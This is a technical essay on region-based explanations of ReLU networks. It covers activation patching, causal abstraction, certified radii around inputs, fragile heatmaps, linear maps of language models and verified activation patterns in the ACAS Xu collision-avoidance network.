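A defender of region explanations can reply that these explanations make claims only about the region, where f, g and h behave identically, so anyone who wants to tell the three apart is asking for an explanation of something else. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to serve a stated purpose, such as prediction or control. If that view is right, we should test the reply against the purposes people want explanations for.

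For small changes to the input, the reply succeeds, because the weights correctly predict how the output of all three networks changes.

Larger changes are harder to predict from the map. If x₂ falls by 2 from the input (2, 1), the map predicts an output of 1, which is right for g but wrong for f and h. Users of f and h could tell from the inequalities that the prediction no longer applies, but not what the correct output is.

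The map is also a poor guide to repairing a network. Suppose a developer wants the network to ignore x₂. In f, deleting the second neuron is enough. In g, the only neuron depends on both inputs, so the developer must instead change the weight that connects x₂ to it. In h, the developer must change a weight and delete a neuron. The map's weights, (1, 1), are the same in all three cases, so they don't indicate which repair to make.

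So the reply works for people who only want to predict outputs inside the region, but not for those who want to change the network or predict its outputs on very different inputs.

### Testing a claim about hidden values

An explanation of the hidden values might claim that a certain neuron carries certain information, which later neurons then use. To test such a claim, researchers change the hidden value, as in the earlier test of N₁₂, and compare the output with what the explanation predicts. The most common technique is activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe in three runs:

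1. Run the network on the original input and store its hidden values.
2. Run it on an altered input that lacks the relevant information.
3. Run it again on one of these inputs, but replace a chosen hidden value with the one from the other run.

Replacing a component's value in the original run with an altered one tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and putting its original value into the altered run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore that behaviour.

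The same kind of swap works between any two inputs. One possible explanation of f is that its first neuron carries x₁ and the network then adds x₂. If we run f on the input (2, 1) but copy in the first neuron's value from the input (5, 3), this explanation predicts 5 + 1 = 6, and f outputs 6. We can split the neuron of g into two identical neurons, each computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with an output weight of 1/2, without changing the function. Each neuron holds 3 at (2, 1) and 8 at (5, 3), so the same swap gives 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. The explanation therefore fails for g, although both inputs lie in the area where f and g always agree.

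The effect of such a swap can't be predicted from the local linear map alone, but it can be predicted from the matrices that are multiplied together to form the map, and that prediction is correct as long as the swap doesn't turn any later neuron on or off.

Matching the network's output is a much weaker test. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that delete most of a network's neurons while trying to preserve its response to one image. Some researchers had taken the surviving neurons to be the critical ones. To show how this could go wrong, Khakzar and colleagues designed a deletion rule and applied it to a VGG-16 image classifier and 1,000 photographs. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been off in the original network and came on only because other neurons were deleted. For a published method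 not designed to fail, the figure was about 8% at its usual settings. A smaller network can therefore reproduce the original's output through a different computation.

Khakzar and colleagues instead choose neurons by their estimated contribution to the output, which excludes every neuron that is off. This avoids the artificial routes, but it can also exclude a neuron that explains the output. In the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), for example, the output is high because a neuron is off.

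### When an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

Interventions need careful controls too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined groups of 12 neurons in small language models, whose neurons aren't plain ReLUs but can be tested in the same way. In one experiment, a model chose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded questions and new countries. A natural interpretation is that the selected neurons helped the model recall the capital.

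The model depended on these neurons, but replacing their values with those from questions about other countries barely changed the answer. The values were nearly constant across questions, so the neurons worked more like a bias than like a memory of a particular city. There was no evidence that they carried information about the question.

A second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is into a run on the two-step question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the right one in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while copying the values of random neurons never did.

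Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four, seven or eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened mostly when the model had little confidence in its original answer. The groups had much less effect on other questions, so they were at least partly specific to their own question. But copying in values from unrelated questions also reduced the right answer's lead considerably, so some of the effect was just disruption.

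Even a well-controlled intervention rests on assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, lists three for activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest. A region explanation needs none of these assumptions because it involves no claim about pathways.

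### Is there only one internal explanation?

A function has only one local linear map on a region, so any two people who compute it correctly will get the same result, but their explanations of the hidden values may differ.

Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and then that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is.

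In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, researchers found 85 circuits, parts of the network that perform the task by themselves, with perfect accuracy. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to assign every neuron a logical operation consistent with its values. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score on this causal test didn't show which algorithm the network used.

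As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but still left more than one. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These networks are small and their tasks simple, but similar results exist for language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for parts that could identify which of two named people receives something in a sentence, penalising overlap with parts already found. Two of the parts they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, yet each achieved 100% accuracy with the rest of the network's connections set to zero. With either one removed, the rest of the network scored about 46%, no better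 than guessing. Largely separate parts can therefore do the task in isolation. It is less clear that both do so in the intact network because, as Khakzar and colleagues point out, removing connections can create routes that weren't there before.

Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that required copying a word from earlier in a sequence. The circuits varied with how common the words were, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use different components for two different rules, and their method detected the difference. Counts like those of Méloux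 and colleagues may therefore exaggerate the disagreement if many of the circuits are variants of one mechanism, although the different algorithms for XOR are harder to reconcile.

### Causal abstraction and the power of the translation

Matching an algorithm to a network under intervention applies causal abstraction. An algorithm abstracts a network if the network's hidden values can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers usually measure this by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps like the one in f for which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

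A great deal depends on which translations are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves it. The theorem has further conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- different inputs never produce identical values in a hidden layer;
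- every layer has some hidden values that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations. On a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, a flexible translation achieved over 80% accuracy with a network with random weights. On the task of identifying the recipient in a sentence, it reached 100% with language models that had random weights and could not do the task. The apparent algorithm must have come largely from the translation. Simple linear translations came close to perfect accuracy only after the language model was fully trained.

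Some causal tests can still be informative despite these results. The translation's accuracy was low on sentences with names it hadn't been trained on, so testing on new cases can expose a translation that has merely memorised its data. ReLU networks also don't always meet the theorem's conditions. For example, g can't implement an algorithm that stores x₁ and then adds x₂. If we replace the stored value with 5, the algorithm should give 6 for the input (2, 1) and 7 for (1, 2). But the hidden neuron of g holds 3 for both inputs, so no translation of that value could produce both answers.

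Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting translations to linear ones if there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers must balance accuracy against complexity, with no agreed way to do so. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but says it needs further theory. It also points out that an algorithm either is or isn't an abstraction of a network, which makes it hard to assess explanations that are partly right.

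### The case for patterns: the polytope lens

If explanations in terms of neurons and algorithms have these problems, activation patterns might be a better place to start. Black, Sharkey and colleagues argue for this approach in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). A single neuron often responds to unrelated things. For instance, one in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. But scaling up all the values in a layer, which leaves their direction unchanged, can switch later neurons on or off and so change the predicted class.

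Black and colleagues propose regions, or polytopes, as the basic unit. They usually define these by the states of the neurons from some hidden layer onwards, so the regions divide the space of that layer's values rather than the input space. They treat a group of neighbouring regions as the unit of meaning. Neighbours differ in the state of a single neuron, so their linear maps should usually be similar. This claim is looser than a region explanation, which is exact but applies only within one region.

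They test three predictions:

1. A direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with one meaning. When Black and colleagues clustered hidden values from InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most clusters had a single recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal. Clustering only the on/off patterns also worked, and one GPT-2 cluster contained words for groups of patients in medical trials. However, many of the directions that they extracted also had a single meaning, which weakens the case for replacing directions.
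2. Borders are denser between things with different meanings. In InceptionV1, Black and colleagues counted the neurons whose states differed between two images and divided by the distance between the images' hidden values. The result was higher for images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew in later layers, and did not appear in an untrained network.
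3. Borders mark the limits within which a direction keeps its meaning. Here they multiplied hidden values by different amounts and looked for borders where the predicted class changed. As the values shrank towards zero, they did cross a dense band of borders. As the values grew, the class often changed where there were few borders.

Black and colleagues consider the first two predictions supported and the third only partly supported. The first two tests show that patterns are correlated with meaning. The third is the only one that intervenes on the network, so its mixed result matters most for the claim that patterns explain what the network does. Black and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no way to break patterns down into features that people can understand separately, and they are unsure whether the approach's benefits justify its complexity.

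The approach hasn't replaced the use of directions. Most work on causal abstraction still assumes that networks store information linearly, according to Sutter and colleagues. But some researchers have continued to use on/off states to study learning. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes a ReLU network's training using a linear network whose pathways switch on in particular contexts, and the two networks learned in closely matching ways. With a second hidden layer, every first-layer neuron stayed on for every input, so only the second layer's states differed between contexts.

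### How much do the on/off states contain?

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, provide the most direct evidence for the importance of on/off states. They write a network's output, leaving out biases, as a sum over all paths from an input to the output:

output = sum over paths of (input value × on/off states along the path × weights along the path).

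Each state is 1 or 0, so a path contributes only if all its neurons are on. For f at (2, −1), the path from x₁ contributes 2 and the path from x₂ contributes nothing.

This lets researchers separate the states from the weights. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained an ordinary ReLU network, froze it, and used it only to determine which neurons in a second network were on for each input. The second network had the same shape but learned its own weights from a random start. For comparison, they also took the states from an untrained network. The table gives accuracy on test images for three of their six set-ups. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

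| Network and data | States from an untrained network | States from a trained network | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 96.02% | 97.82% | 98.14% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 58.92% | 63.06% | 67.02% |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | 67.09% | 79.68% | 80.32% |

In the last row, learned states recovered about 95% of the difference between untrained states and the ordinary network. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the useful information is in the states. That is too strong as a general claim, because learned states recovered only about half of the difference in the middle row. The weights also achieved 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with untrained states, where guessing would give 10%. Fiat and colleagues, whose earlier work Lakshminarayanan and Singh discuss, tested the hypothesis that ReLU networks owe their success mainly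 to training the weights. In support of it, they found that ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer did only slightly better than similar networks with fixed random states.

The states improve during training. When Lakshminarayanan and Singh took them from a network after 10 passes through the data, the second network reached 72%. With states taken after 60 passes, it reached about 79%. *Deep Gated Networks* (2020) also found that as a network learned to distinguish handwritten fours from sevens, the sets of neurons that different images shared gradually changed.

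These experiments support activation patterns as a unit of explanation, but not the local linear map of a single region. The second network used the original's whole process for assigning states to inputs, which a region explanation holds fixed. Its weights were new, so its local linear maps could be quite different from the original's even where the patterns were identical. With average pooling, the second network was still almost as accurate as the original.

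## How far the region extends around an input, and which networks have one

A region explanation is exact only inside its region, so its usefulness depends on how far an input can move before a neuron switches on or off, and how much the linear function's weights change when one does. A short formula gives the distance to the nearest border. This distance can be tiny in ordinary image classifiers, and many current networks, including most language models, have no regions where they are exactly linear.

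### Deriving the certified radius

Within a region, the sum z of each hidden neuron is a linear function of the network's input. Let g be the gradient of z. If the input moves a distance t, z changes by at most t‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. A move straight along g, or straight against it, reaches this maximum. The neuron switches when z reaches zero, so the shortest move that can switch it has length |z|/‖g‖. The certified radius is the smallest of these distances:

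r = minimum of |z| / ‖g‖ over all hidden neurons.

*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) proves that a ball of this radius is the largest that fits inside the region. The borders of deeper neurons bend only where an earlier neuron switches, which never happens inside the ball. The local linear map may stay the same beyond the radius, because neighbouring regions can share a map.

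In the two-input network of Gopinath and colleagues, the distances at (1, −2) are as follows.

| Neuron | Sum z | Gradient g | Distance to border |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₁₁ | 3 | (1, −1) | 2.12 |
| N₁₂ | −1 | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| N₂₁ | 1.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | 2.12 |
| N₂₂ | −1.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 2.12 |

The certified radius is therefore 0.71, although the network assigns class 1 to every input closer than about 2.12. The certified radius is zero at (1, −1), which lies on the border of N₁₂.

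The gradient must be taken with respect to the network's input. Dividing 1.5 by the length of N₂₁'s own weights, (0.5, −0.2), would give a distance of 2.79, which is too large, and Re3's "safe ranges" have the same flaw.

Lee and colleagues find all the gradients by holding the on/off states fixed, which makes every neuron's sum a linear function of the input. They run this fixed network on an input of all zeros, then once per feature on an input with a 1 for that feature and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the all-zeros run's sums from a feature's run gives every neuron's rate of change for that feature. A 784-pixel image needs 785 runs, which a graphics processor can do in parallel.

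The formula uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Other distances give different radii for the same region. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all features, the formula divides by the largest absolute value in g, and the radius at (1, −2) is 1. If distance is the largest absolute change to any one feature, the formula divides by the sum of the absolute values in g, and the radius is 0.5. A certificate is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which distance it uses.

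### Measured radii on handwritten digits

Lee and colleagues measured the radii for 10,000 MNIST test images in a network with four hidden layers of 300 neurons. They also trained two versions of the network with a penalty that grows when a neuron's weighted sum is close to zero or its gradient is large. Training to reduce this penalty pushes the borders away from the training images.

| Training | Accuracy | Linear regions containing the test images | Median Euclidean radius | Median total-change radius |
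|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0053 |
| With penalty | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.0530 |
| With stronger penalty | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.1593 |

These radii are for pixel values between 0 and 1. The networks received rescaled pixels, but Lee and colleagues converted the results back to the original scale. With the usual 256 grey levels, one step is about 0.0039, so a Euclidean radius of 0.0006 lets a single pixel change by only about 0.15 of a step. For at least three-quarters of the test images, the ordinary network's Euclidean ball contains no other image that 256 grey levels can represent.

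The total-change radius gives a slightly better guarantee. For at least half of the images, any single pixel can change by one step without switching a neuron. This is compatible with the Euclidean result, because a Euclidean ball large enough to include every such change would also include tiny changes spread over many pixels, some of which switch a neuron. For the median image, the total-change guarantee doesn't cover changing two pixels by one step each.

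The penalty increased the median Euclidean radius 15-fold at equal accuracy. A stronger penalty increased it about 50-fold but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. With the stronger penalty, the median ball includes any one-step change to up to 57 of the 784 pixels. That covers faint noise, but not a thicker pen stroke or a shifted digit.

In the ordinary network, every test image had its own set of weights. In the 98% version trained with the penalty, images that shared a region always had the same label. But in the 97% version, some regions contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as 1 and 7. Because these images share a pattern and weights, those alone can't explain why the network calls one a 1 and another a 7, as with the boots and bags of Chu and colleagues.

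A certified radius measures only the distance to the nearest of 1,200 borders, so a region with a small radius may extend much further in other directions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compared four ways of training a network on a two-dimensional dataset. An ordinary supervised classifier had the most regions and the most elongated ones, while self-distillation, which trains without labels, produced the largest regions on average. A ball inside an elongated region can't reach its far ends, so the radius can greatly understate how far the explanation applies.

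To test a particular change, it is simpler to check that the changed input has the same pattern as the original, which is enough because regions are convex. Lee and colleagues used this test on a network that identifies speakers from recordings, to find how far each feature could change while the others stayed fixed. These ranges are more informative than a radius, but they don't guarantee anything when several features change at once.

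### What changes at a border

The network's output is continuous across a border between regions, but the weights of its linear map can jump. Suppose a single neuron switches on, and each unit of its output changes the score by v. The new map equals the old one plus v·z, where z is the neuron's value before activation. At the border z is zero, so the two maps give the same score there, but their weights differ by v·g, where g is the gradient of z with respect to the input.

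For example, moving from (1, −2) towards (2, −1) crosses the border of N₁₂ at (1.5, −1.5), where both maps give class 1 a lead of 3. Beyond the border, each unit of N₁₂ lowers N₂₁ by 0.2, which lowers class 1's lead by 0.4. The gradient of N₁₂ is (1, 1), so the weights change by −0.4 × (1, 1), from (1, −1) to (0.6, −1.4).

The jump is therefore small if the neuron has little effect on the score, and zero if it has none. Neighbouring regions can have nearly the same map, so a tiny certified radius doesn't by itself show that the explanation changes much just outside it; the size of the change has to be measured.

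In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) compared the number of linear regions with how much the function bends, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They shifted training images around a small circle and followed the network's scores along the path between the shifted copies. For each stretch of the path, they counted the regions crossed and measured how far the scores departed from a straight line between the ends of that stretch. The two measures were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27, so the function did not reliably bend more where the path crossed more regions.

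They also trained networks of increasing width on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong. Once the networks were wide enough to fit all the training labels, widening them further still added regions but made the scores more nearly linear. Neighbouring maps must have become more alike, at least in their effect along these paths. But the maps' weights could still change in directions the paths didn't follow. The result is therefore stronger support for using a map to predict scores just outside its region than for trusting every pixel of a heatmap.

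In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) compared the linear maps that networks apply in different regions. Even in simple networks, fewer than 1% of MNIST images shared a region. They grouped the maps for each class's score into clusters and replaced each map with its cluster's average. With ten clusters per class, accuracy fell only from 99.08% to 96.60% for an Inception network, but from 98.92% to 81.66% for a ResNet.

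This suggests that the maps are quite redundant, but less so than the accuracy implies. The procedure chooses a cluster by first computing the image's own map with the original network, and that choice may already contain a lot of information about the class. With only one cluster per class, which removes the choice, the Inception network's accuracy was 9.74%, no better than guessing. Averaged maps can also preserve the predicted class while changing which pixels appear most important.

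### Stable decisions with fragile explanations

Heatmaps can change a great deal while the decision stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 levels, which left the predicted class unchanged. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards, whether importance was measured by plain gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT.

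Changes designed to mislead had a stronger effect. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck without changing the predicted class. To find such changes, Ghorbani and colleagues had to replace the ReLUs temporarily with a smooth approximation. The weights are constant inside a region of the original network, so small steps can't be used to find which direction would change them. The resulting images still changed the original network's heatmaps.

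The randomly altered heatmaps look less different than the 30% figure suggests. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes mainly affected small patches and left the overall shape of the heatmap much the same. Such changes could badly mislead someone who reads individual pixels, but may make little difference to someone who wants to know roughly which part of a photograph matters.

These changes are also far larger than typical certified radii. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 8 levels moves it a Euclidean distance of about 0.88, more than a thousand times the median radius in the ordinary MNIST network. The results therefore don't contradict any certificate, but they show that a certificate for a tiny ball is no reason to expect the same heatmap for every image that a person can't distinguish from the original.

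Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the two heatmaps differ because the network itself is fragile. If so, a region explanation can be accurate even though it is unstable. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction assumption, however, the difference between the heatmaps would count as evidence that they are unfaithful.

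### How regions change during training

Training moves the borders, so region size depends on when it is measured. Gamba and colleagues found that in every setting, at least 79% of paths crossed more regions after training than before. But *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes experiments in which the number of regions near the training data dropped rather suddenly late in training, as the networks became harder to fool with small changes. Both can be true if regions multiply at first and some disappear later.

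*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites a finding by Humayun and colleagues that regions migrate from the data towards the decision boundary late in training. Typical inputs would then have more room around them and borderline inputs less. That is a drawback for region explanations, because people often want an explanation when a decision was close. In its own experiments, the paper counts how many neurons switch on or off along lines between held-out examples. A formula predicts these counts accurately for untrained networks, but training changes them in ways that depend strongly on whether the two examples belong to the same class.

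*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures how deep inside the regions a network's hidden values lie, using the distance from each layer's values to the borders of its neurons. This is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't give a certified radius because the distances are between hidden values rather than inputs.

The on/off states also tend to settle before the weights do. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) trained 18 combinations of network and dataset. After every batch of training data, they recorded how much the weights had changed and what fraction of neurons had changed state on a fixed set of validation inputs. On a common scale, the patterns showed less cumulative change than the weights in 17 of the 18 cases, with a simple MNIST network as the exception. The ratio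 of weight change to pattern change averaged 3.85. This ratio compares the shapes of two curves, so it doesn't mean that patterns settled 3.85 times sooner.

Pérez-Corral and colleagues also prove that, for almost every network and input, a small enough change to the network's weights leaves the pattern unchanged. The local linear map can still change, since it is a product of those weights. So after a minor update, the old list of on/off states for an input may still be right even though the old heatmap is wrong. A certified radius also needs recalculating, because the region's borders move with the weights.

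### Explaining a network or replacing it

If fragile heatmaps reflect a fragile network, training for larger regions addresses the cause. But it produces a different network, and a region explanation of the new network doesn't explain decisions the old one already made, even if both are equally accurate. Two networks can both get 98% of digits right while making different mistakes and relying on different pixels. Retraining therefore can't help a bank explain why it refused a loan, but it is a reasonable design choice for a developer who has not yet released a system, like removing biases or pruning a network to make its explanations shorter.

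One could instead average the original network's local linear weights over many nearby inputs. This doesn't change the network and usually gives a steadier heatmap, but the average may not match the linear map of any region, so it lacks the exactness that made region explanations attractive.

Retraining for stability needn't reduce accuracy much, at least on easy tasks. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained MNIST networks on images altered to disturb their heatmaps. The heatmaps became much more robust, with little effect on accuracy. They also looked better on unaltered images, though that is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

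The benefits were much smaller on realistic images. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on photographs with about 270,000 input values each, too many for them to compute certified radii. Instead, they searched for the changes of up to 8/256 per value that would alter the gradient most. Training for larger regions reduced the median distortion they found from 1,118 to 1,047, or about 6%, with no loss of accuracy. The largest distortion they found fell more, from 5,474 to 3,883. Because these figures come from a search, larger distortions may exist. Only about 4% of the altered images changed class (40 of 1,024 in the retrained network and 42 in the ordinary one), so the heatmaps remained much less stable than the decisions.

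Larger regions can also make explanations less informative. In a two-dimensional example by Lee and colleagues, the penalty created a central region where all the weights were zero, which let the gradient change direction smoothly between the surrounding regions. The explanation there is exact and stable, but it gives no information about either feature. Anyone who trains for a large certified radius should therefore check that the weights are still informative.

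### Networks without exact regions

Exact regions require every part of the network to be piecewise linear. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, is piecewise linear, but it adds N − 1 inequalities for each group of N values, one for every value that must stay below the largest. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend average pooling, which adds none.

Three components of most modern language models do not qualify:

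- Smooth activation functions, such as Swish, have no on/off states to fix.
- Layer normalisation and its variants divide a layer's values by a measure of their spread, which changes with the input.
- Attention mixes information from different tokens (words or parts of words) in proportions that themselves depend on the input.

Pérez-Corral and colleagues put ReLUs back into several such language and vision models, but they tracked patterns only in the blocks that contain ReLUs, because attention falls outside the piecewise linear analysis. Two inputs with identical patterns in those blocks can still go through different linear maps.

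*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) nevertheless reproduces the outputs of language models with a linear map. The method runs a model on a text, stores the divisors in the normalisation layers, the nonlinear factors in the activation functions and the mixing proportions in attention, and then treats these values as constants. The remaining computation is linear in the input tokens' vectors, so each token gets a matrix, and the model's output vector is the sum of each matrix times its token's vector. For models including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the error was about one part in a million at standard numerical precision and one in a thousand at half precision.

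Freezing these values resembles fixing the on/off states of a ReLU network, but the result is much weaker. Swish multiplies its input x by a factor, sigmoid(x), that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the factor is 0.731, so the frozen map is 0.731x, which gives the exact output at that point. At x = 2 it gives 1.46, while the true output is 1.76. The map is wrong even for tiny changes around x = 1, where the true slope is 0.928 rather than 0.731, because it leaves out the change in the factor. For a ReLU the factor is 1 or 0 and stays constant until the neuron switches, so the frozen map is exact throughout the region.

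A nearly perfect match at one input is weak evidence, because infinitely many matrices produce a given output from any nonzero input vector. Golden's matrices are more interesting than arbitrary ones because they come from the model's own weights and stored values. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main components corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "most", and "most" was one model's prediction for the next word. But the match doesn't guarantee anything about neighbouring inputs, and Golden acknowledges that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance away.

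Golden replies that neighbourhoods matter less for language models, because real inputs are sequences of tokens and never fall between them. This does make a ball around an input less relevant, but people still want to know what would happen if one word were different. To find out, the method must compute a new set of matrices. Comparing the two sets is also hard, because each matrix has about 9.4 million entries in a model with 3,072 numbers per token.

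In a pilot experiment, Golden applied the matrices from "The Golden Gate" to other sentences and blended the results into the models' hidden values. One model had originally continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of two people. After the blending, it wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrices evidently carry information about the bridge that can influence a model's output, but the experiment doesn't show how the model processes the new sentence without this intervention.

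For a smooth network, the closest equivalent of a certified radius would be a proven limit on how fast the true gradient changes around an input. A gradient with such a limit counts as informative under the theorem of Günther and colleagues. Golden's method provides no such limit, and its matrices are not the true gradient.

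## Explaining a decision by the state of only some neurons

Many activation regions contain only one known input, so an explanation that covers just that region applies to little else. Fixing the states of fewer neurons gives a larger region, but the network no longer computes a single linear function across it. The explanation then takes the form "these neurons were in these states, and that guarantees this class". It gives no weights for the input features and can't be used to calculate a score.

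### Patterns across layers and within one layer

Gopinath and colleagues (2019) use partial patterns in two ways. One is the input property, which uses a closed pattern. When a closed pattern fixes a neuron, it also fixes every neuron that feeds into it, so the matching inputs form a convex set. The network can still be nonlinear on this set, because neurons outside the pattern can switch on or off.

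A layer property fixes the states of neurons in one layer and leaves neurons in all earlier layers free, so the matching inputs usually form many separate convex pieces. Gopinath and colleagues want this because two images of the same digit can have very different pixels and still produce similar activations in a late layer. They measure how widely a pattern applies by its support, which in practice is the number of known inputs that match it.

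### Removing neurons with a verifier's help

Checking every closed pattern to find the one with the fewest neurons would take far too long. Gopinath and colleagues use a greedy procedure instead:

1. Run the network on an input, record the full pattern, and ask a verifier whether the pattern guarantees the class. If it doesn't, add the comparison of class scores as an extra condition and stop.
2. Free all the neurons in the last hidden layer and ask again. Continue towards the input, one layer at a time, until the guarantee fails.
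3. Restore the layer where it failed, then free that layer's neurons one by one. Leave a neuron free if the guarantee survives without it, and restore it otherwise.

The resulting pattern is minimal, meaning that no closed pattern with only some of its neurons would still guarantee the class. The procedure calls the verifier at most n + m times for a network with n layers of at most m neurons each.

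In the two-input network, starting from the activation pattern of (1, −1), the procedure can drop the conditions on the second layer's neurons. Dropping those on the first layer as well breaks the guarantee, so the procedure restores them and tries dropping each one separately. Without the condition on N₁₂, the input (4, 3) matches the pattern, but the network assigns it class 2. Without the condition on N₁₁, the input (−1, 0) matches and gives a tie. The minimal pattern is therefore N₁₁ on and N₁₂ off.

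The same procedure stops earlier when it starts from (1, 0), because the network assigns (4, 3) to class 2 even though it has the same first-layer states. N₂₁ has to stay in the pattern to exclude the tie at (2, 1), but N₂₂ can be removed, which leaves three neurons, all on.

A verifier may need hours for one question about a larger network, so Gopinath and colleagues also learn patterns from data. For many inputs, they record which neurons in a layer are on, then train a decision tree to predict the class from these states. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern. They discard any candidate that matches a known input of another class, then send the rest to the verifier, starting with those that match the most inputs. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they add to the pattern every other neuron in the layer that has the same state for all the matching inputs. If that isn't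 enough, they fix every neuron in the layer to its state for one input.

### Collision avoidance and handwritten digits

The main test used a network from ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. It chooses between "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn, based on readings such as an intruder's distance, direction and speed.

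One pattern in the fifth layer matched 109,417 of the 384,221 known inputs, all of them clear of conflict. The verifier could not prove this pattern as the tree had learned it, but Gopinath and colleagues proved a strengthened version within five minutes, after two rounds of refinement. The strengthened version they used in a later proof fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The count of 109,417 inputs therefore applies to the learned pattern, not to the more restrictive one they proved.

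They also built input properties from the layer pattern by adding the states of the neurons in earlier layers. They proved all 3,600 properties they extracted, in about a minute each. Together these properties covered 5,532 known inputs, or about 1.5 each. The convex regions were tiny even though the network had only a handful of input variables, and nearly all the gain in coverage came from joining many regions.

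The verified pattern was useful in other proofs. One can prove that the network decides "clear of conflict" for every input in a range by showing that all inputs in the range produce the pattern and that all inputs producing the pattern lead to that decision. For one such range, this took 7 minutes instead of 31.

The results on MNIST varied more. In a small network with ten layers of ten neurons, one pattern for the digit 9 fixed all 100 neurons and matched a single training image, while a pattern of six neurons in the seventh layer matched 5,145 images of the digit 6. A pattern can also fit all the data without guaranteeing the class. Some attempted proofs failed and produced images that resembled real ones and matched the pattern, but the network classified them differently.

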